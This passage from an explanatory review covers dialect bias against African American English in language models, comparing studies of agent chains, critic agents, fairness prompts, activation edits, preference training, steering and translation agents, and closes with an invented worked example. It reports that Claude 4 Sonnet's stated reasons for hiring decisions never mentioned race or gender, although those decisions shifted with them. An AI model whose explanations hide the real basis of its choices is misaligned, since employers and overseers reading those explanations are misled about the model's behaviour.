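The evidence is limited because each average covers 120 answers from only 15 pairs of sentences. Even if the answers were independent, only Haiku's improvement would be clearly larger than chance would explain. Llama's would be borderline, and Phi had little bias to remove. Haiku's gaps of 0.38 with three agents and 0.67 with a simple role prompt are also too close to tell which method is better.

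The sentence pairs are also uneven. Four differ only in spellings such as "comin" or "tryna". In one of these, even the SAE version contains "ain't", so the pair tests little besides the missing "g" in "doin". Other pairs change more than the dialect. For example, "I am exhausted" became "I be tired as hell", which adds a mild swear word and turns a statement about the present into one about a habit. A model could respond to either change without any prejudice against AAE.

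The judge may share the models' stereotypes and may also favor answers that avoid the question. With the reasoning prompt, Haiku sometimes declined to choose any adjectives or names. Declining to guess someone's character from one sentence is reasonable, but a similar refusal would be unhelpful if the user had asked for something useful.

A gap can also shrink because scores cannot fall below 1. Llama's average scores fell from 2.33 to 1.26 for SAE and from 3.52 to 1.77 for AAE. The gap narrowed, but if we subtract 1 from each score, the AAE score rose from about 1.9 times the SAE score to about 3 times. The answers probably contained fewer stereotypes about everyone, which is a benefit, but it is less clear that the remaining stereotypes were spread more evenly.

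Ullasci and colleagues describe their results as exploratory, which seems right. The results are encouraging evidence that a critic can reduce dialect stereotypes, at least when it is instructed to look for them. The study had no condition in which a single agent drafted, criticised and revised its own answer, so the benefit may come from reviewing and revising the answer rather than from using several agents.

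### How the results could fit together

| Study | What later agents did | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Chose among three people, considering their demographics | Concentration of the choice | Usually grew |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Cooperated, debated or competed, often for a group | Conversations free of stereotypes | Fell sharply with competition |
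| Wu and colleagues | Predicted exam failure, some with a hidden bias | Shift towards the favoured gender | Exceeded the sum clearly for one model |
| Madigan and colleagues | Debated until they agreed | Differences in how well predictions worked for men and women | Small falls, some large rises |
| Ullasci and colleagues | Looked for stereotypes and rewrote the answer | Another model's bias score | Fell |

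The instructions are probably the main reason the two studies found opposite results. Concentration grew in the study where the prompts told agents to weigh age, race and gender, while dialect stereotypes shrank in the study where the prompts told a critic to remove unsupported assumptions. Both results are what one would expect from systems that follow instructions.

Li and colleagues also tested a chain with an agent fairly similar to a critic, a "reflector" that evaluated the earlier agents' judgements. The reflector's Gini score was lower than the previous agent's in six of the eight models, and in three of those it was below where the chain had started. A summariser then raised the score in all eight. In the dialect study, the reviser came last, so no later agent could undo its work. This suggests that a reviewer's position matters, although the reflector's prompt didn't tell it to look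 for stereotypes.

The tasks differ in whether they offer a neutral answer. A critic can reply that a sentence reveals nothing about the writer's intelligence, but an agent deciding who gets a kidney has to choose, and the most neutral answer it can give is to assign equal probabilities. Each agent also repeats the earlier argument in favour of one person, which makes that person look like the safer choice.

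The measures can give conflicting results for the same conversation. Suppose the first agent gives three job applicants of the same age 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 without a good reason, and a reviewer changes this to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 because the first applicant has the right licence. The Gini score rises, although the decision now has a better basis. Someone who scored the explanations for stereotypes would probably report an improvement.

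The choice of models may also matter. Okawa's theory predicts that mixed groups are less prone to a biased consensus, and the mixed groups in the credit and income study usually became slightly less biased. But when Li and colleagues combined DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o-mini, the Gini score still grew by 44%, compared with 20% for DeepSeek-R1 alone and 104% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

A better test would keep the task and the bias measure fixed and change only the handover. Testers could write the same refund requests in Standard American English and African American English, then compare the first agent's decisions with the final ones. They would need at least four versions: one agent deciding once, one agent revising its own decision, a second agent with no special instructions, and a second agent told to check for unsupported assumptions. If bias grew only with the second agent that had no special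 instructions, the handover would be the likely cause.

The test should also vary whether the second agent sees the customer's original message. In most of these studies, later agents saw the original question or record as well as the earlier answers, so they could check those answers against it. A company might pass on only a summary to save time, and the second agent then couldn't check the summary against the original message.

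## Reducing the gaps and checking the result

A developer who finds a gap has to decide what should be equal before choosing a fix. One aim is equal accuracy, so that a tenant who asks about a deposit gets the same facts in either dialect. Another is equal judgement, so that a rental application gets the same score whichever dialect the applicant writes in. A third is for the model to reply in the user's dialect, or at least to avoid changing it when completing the user's sentences.

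These aims can conflict. A model that couldn't distinguish AAE from SAE might judge applicants fairly, but it couldn't finish an AAE text message in AAE.

### What users want a model to do

Sandoval and colleagues surveyed 104 Black Americans, all of whom were familiar with African American English. Many wanted language models to use Standard American English in formal settings and to let them choose the dialect elsewhere. Their preferences depended heavily on the task.

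| Setting | Always SAE | Always AAE | User chooses | Automatic matching | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email autocomplete | 72 | 5 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Customer-service chatbot | 43 | 12 | 22 | 16 | 11 |
| Educational avatar | 40 | 8 | 36 | 12 | 8 |
| Professional assistant | 35 | 7 | 39 | 14 | 9 |
| Personal assistant | 30 | 13 | 35 | 21 | 5 |
| Household assistant | 27 | 20 | 32 | 15 | 10 |
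| Text-message autocomplete | 22 | 7 | 34 | 34 | 7 |

Automatic matching never got more than a third of the votes, and only three people wanted it for email. Making every product copy the user's dialect would therefore go against what most respondents asked for.

Survey answers may not match how people behave, but an experiment had a similar result. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 498 AAE speakers watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details such as the colour of a watch. An assistant offered suggestions in AAE for one video and in SAE for the other, and participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves. They relied more on the SAE assistant, trusted it more and preferred it, although the researchers had predicted more reliance on the AAE one.

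People's reactions may also depend on whether a chatbot writes or speaks. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that wrote in AAE did no better than SAE ones, even among AAE speakers, but people preferred an African American voice in spoken conversations. Participants judged other people's conversations with the chatbots, so they might have reacted differently to a chatbot that addressed them directly.

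Neither experiment supports changing the user's own words. Someone may be happy with answers in SAE and still dislike an autocomplete that turns "ain't nobody called" into "nobody has called". A sensible default is probably to understand AAE, answer in SAE, and offer a setting for people who want something else.

### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest fix is to instruct the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions on hiring decisions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. When the prompt contained little more than a résumé and a request for a decision, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero.

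They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even though the anti-bias instructions stayed in the prompt. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from about 2 points to 11. With Meta's company description, gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

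All these gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones, and the smaller gender gaps favoured women. The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed an obvious possible cause, the language about diversity in Meta's description.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or gender signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. An employer who tested an instruction only on a simple prompt, or who only read the model's reasons, could easily conclude that the problem was solved.

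### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing models' internal calculations. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks gave models short scenarios about people from two racial groups and averaged the activations for each group. They then scaled the difference between the two averages to get a direction that tracks race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

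Every activation has a position along the race direction. The edit moves that position to the midpoint between the two group averages:

new activation = old activation − (position − midpoint) × direction

Suppose the average position is 7 for White-associated names and 3 for Black-associated names. The edit moves activations to the midpoint, 5, so one at 6.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 3.2 moves up by 1.8. It doesn't change the parts of the activation at right angles to this direction, which should preserve most of what the model represents about the applicant's experience. The researchers applied the edit to every token in every layer. A cruder version that set the position to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

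On four openly available models, the midpoint edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when a résumé signalled race only through a college, such as Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. This suggests the direction represents race more generally, not just a list of names.

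The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A company might prefer to switch models rather than accept a 3.7-point drop. The edit also requires access to a model's activations, so an employer who rents a commercial model can't apply it.

Karvonen and Marks did not test dialect, and removing race may not be enough to remove dialect bias. In Tonneau and colleagues' audit, OLMo 2 never predicted that an AAE writer was Black but still answered AAE and SAE prompts differently. Editing the race direction could leave that difference in place.

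### Training on human preferences

Changing a model's training would help everyone who uses it, including people who can't edit its activations. Hofmann and colleagues found that human-feedback training improved what models said about Black people but not what they associated with AAE. But they compared finished models, which also differed in other ways. For *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did this training themselves and measured the same models before and after.

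The researchers tried three training methods on Llama 3 8B. DPO and ORPO train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, while RLOO uses a separate reward model. Most of the training data came from an Anthropic collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers measured covert bias with matched guise probing.

Before training, Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with AAE and neutral ones with SAE. This pattern remained after all three methods. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern, which also mostly remained after DPO.

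After DPO, Llama 3's association scores rose by a similar amount for nearly every trait. The average rise was 0.175, which makes a trait about 19% more likely after AAE relative to SAE, and the standard deviation of the changes was only 0.031. If "lazy" and "intelligent" both become 19% more likely, the model's preference between them stays the same. The overt scores changed much less evenly, with a standard deviation of 0.232, although the researchers had few racial labels to test and these measurements are noisy.

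Adding AAE to the training data didn't help much either. Barnhart and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate 74,806 preference examples into AAE. Training on them raised the scores by 0.157, again almost uniformly. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary instructions before DPO made its associations even harder to change. Scores then rose by an average of 0.053, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

This is good evidence that general training for harmlessness doesn't remove covert dialect bias as a by-product, but weaker evidence that other kinds of training would fail too. The preference data were not designed to teach equal treatment of dialects, and the AAE examples were only translations of the same material. The researchers also used two small models and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A developer who trained a model to judge matched texts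 the same way might do better.

### Steering a model towards AAE

The edit to the race direction removes a signal, but a model that keeps turning AAE into SAE needs to respond more strongly to the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tests a way to strengthen that response in six openly available models with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers split AAE tweets and their SAE translations into a beginning and an ending. They gave each model a beginning and asked whether the AAE or SAE ending continued it better. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across all the tweets, Phi-4 chose the SAE ending after 59.9% of AAE beginnings, Gemma-3 usually chose the AAE ending, and a DeepSeek model chose each about equally often. When the researchers measured probabilities instead, the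 SAE endings were easier for all six models to predict, even after AAE beginnings. Sentences with double negatives, such as "ain't nobody", produced the strongest preference for SAE.

The percentages depend heavily on where the researchers cut the tweets. With a cut at the midpoint, Phi-4 chose the AAE ending 60.1% of the time instead of 40.1%. The probability measure hardly changed, so it is the better evidence. Some of the preference may still be for standard spelling. One AAE ending has "Then" for "than" and "Upp" for "up", and the audit had no SAE version with typos for comparison.

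*Activation steering* adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. The researchers found the direction by averaging the difference in activations between the AAE and SAE texts in 7,000 pairs. To choose where to add it, they scrambled the model's representation of the AAE features, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. They picked the four layers where this best restored a preference for AAE endings, and steered the most influential one most strongly.

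The table shows how often each model chose the ending that matched the dialect of the beginning, on 2,000 held-out pairs.

| Model | AAE match before | AAE match with LoRA | AAE match with steering | SAE match before | SAE match with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% | 79.7% | 78.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
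| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Steering raised the AAE match by about 21 points on average and LoRA by about 9, but the models were still far better at matching SAE. Prompting raised the AAE match by 2 to 10 points, but one of the two prompts told models to judge only by meaning and ignore dialect. Both endings had the same meaning, so that prompt gave the models no reason to choose the AAE one.

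Three AAE speakers also compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which model had been steered. They judged the steered version a better match for the writer's dialect in 73.0% of ratings and the original in 9.8%. They flagged exaggerated AAE in 5.1% of the steered continuations and 35.2% of the original ones. The raters belonged to the research team, so an outside panel would be a useful check.

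The side effects depend on the steering strength. At the chosen strength, SAE text became less than 5% harder to predict for five models, but 19.4% harder for Phi-3. On a separate tuning set, Phi-4's AAE match reached 70% at the highest strength, while its SAE match fell from 89% to 68%. Scores on general knowledge and maths changed by no more than 2.5 points. The researchers found no evidence of harm, but with only 500 questions, their knowledge test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points.

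Steering also reduced unequal judgement in sentiment labelling. Phi-4 gave the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same label 86% of the time, up from 74%. The researchers did not test whether the steered models still judged AAE speakers to be lazy or less employable, and those judgements could persist even in a model that has learned to write in AAE.

The survey suggests that steering could suit text messages if the user has turned it on, but most respondents wanted email autocomplete to stay in SAE.

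### Translating the question before answering it

A developer can also change the system around the model instead of the model itself. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two agents. A dialect agent receives a short description of the user's dialect and translates the question into SAE. A privacy agent answers it from the policy. The dialect agent then compares the answer with the original question and can send it back for revision.

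The table shows results on questions about the privacy policies of mobile apps. Scores are out of 100 and combine the share of the system's selected sentences that are relevant with the share of all relevant sentences that it selects. The average and the largest gap cover SAE and five other varieties, including rural AAE. "Examples" means the prompt contained eight worked examples.

| System | SAE | Rural AAE | Average | Largest gap |
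|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 39.4 | 34.4 | 33.5 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, two agents | 60.1 | 58.8 | 58.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, examples | 60.5 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, two agents, examples | 61.1 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) alone, examples | 58.1 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B), two agents, examples | 53.3 | 60.6 | 57.2 | 7.3 |

Without examples, the two agents raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 24.4 points on rural AAE and 20.7 points on SAE. The SAE questions needed no translation, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as clearer instructions or the second look at the answer. With examples, the gains were much smaller, at 2.2 points for rural AAE and 0.6 for SAE, but a larger share went to the people the system was meant to help.

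The review stage corrected some errors and caused others. Without examples, the dialect agent overrode about 23 of every 100 answers, correcting 14 or 15 and making 5 or 6 wrong. The reviewer was therefore worth including, as were the critic and reviser described in the previous section, which reduced dialect stereotypes.

The test probably makes translation look easier than it is. A program created the dialect questions by applying rules to SAE, so the dialect agent mostly had to undo those rules. Klisura and colleagues illustrate this with "Does y'all sell my datums?", which few AAE speakers would write. Real messages contain idioms and distinctions that SAE doesn't mark in the same way. If a translator drops the habitual meaning of "be", for example, the translation may read fluently but describes a different problem.

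Klisura and colleagues also warn that converting everything to SAE may reinforce the idea that only SAE is legitimate. That concern seems most serious when the user sees the converted text, or when the system stores it as the user's words. A hidden translation that helps a search find the right paragraph does less harm, as long as the system keeps the original and can check against it. Their design does this by giving the dialect agent the original question again before it approves an answer.

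### A worked before-and-after check

The DeepSeek results show why the average score alone isn't enough to judge whether a change worked. Adding the second agent raised the average and the score for rural AAE, but the score for SAE fell by 4.8 points and the largest gap grew.

Suppose the internet provider from the earlier example adds a translator to its support agent. It has 1,000 matched requests that AAE speakers wrote in both dialects. None of them were used to design the translator. The company first runs the old system twice on these requests to measure the noise floor. It then adds the translator, changes no other settings, and repeats all the tests. The results below are invented.

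| Test | Groups compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt bias: agent's notes call the customer rude | White, Black (stated) | 5%, 5% | 5%, 5% |
| Covert bias: agent's notes call the customer rude | SAE, AAE | 5%, 14% | 5%, 6% |
| Accuracy: single questions answered correctly | SAE, AAE | 88%, 80% | 88%, 85% |
| Refusals: single questions not answered | SAE, AAE | 3%, 4% | 3%, 9% |
| Finished task: correct repair booked | SAE, AAE | 78%, 70% | 78%, 62% |

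The overt test uses the same SAE message with a different stated race and shows no gap before or after. The covert gap falls from nine points to one, because the agent that writes the notes no longer sees any AAE. The accuracy gap falls from eight points to three.

However, more AAE writers now get no answer, because the translator sometimes asks them to rephrase. The gap in finished repairs also doubles, from eight percentage points to sixteen. With 1,000 conversations per dialect, a fall from 70% to 62% is much larger than chance would normally produce.

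Accuracy and the number of finished repairs can move in opposite directions because answering a question takes one translated message, while arranging a repair takes several. When the company reads the failed conversations, it might find that the translator keeps describing recurring faults as current ones. The agent then checks for an outage, finds none, and closes the case without booking a technician.

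The company could respond by showing the agent both the original message and the translation. That may fix the bookings, but the agent that describes the customer would see the AAE text again, so the covert gap could return. The company would have to rerun all five tests. It should also check the scores for SAE, since a gap can close just because the system has become worse for SAE speakers.
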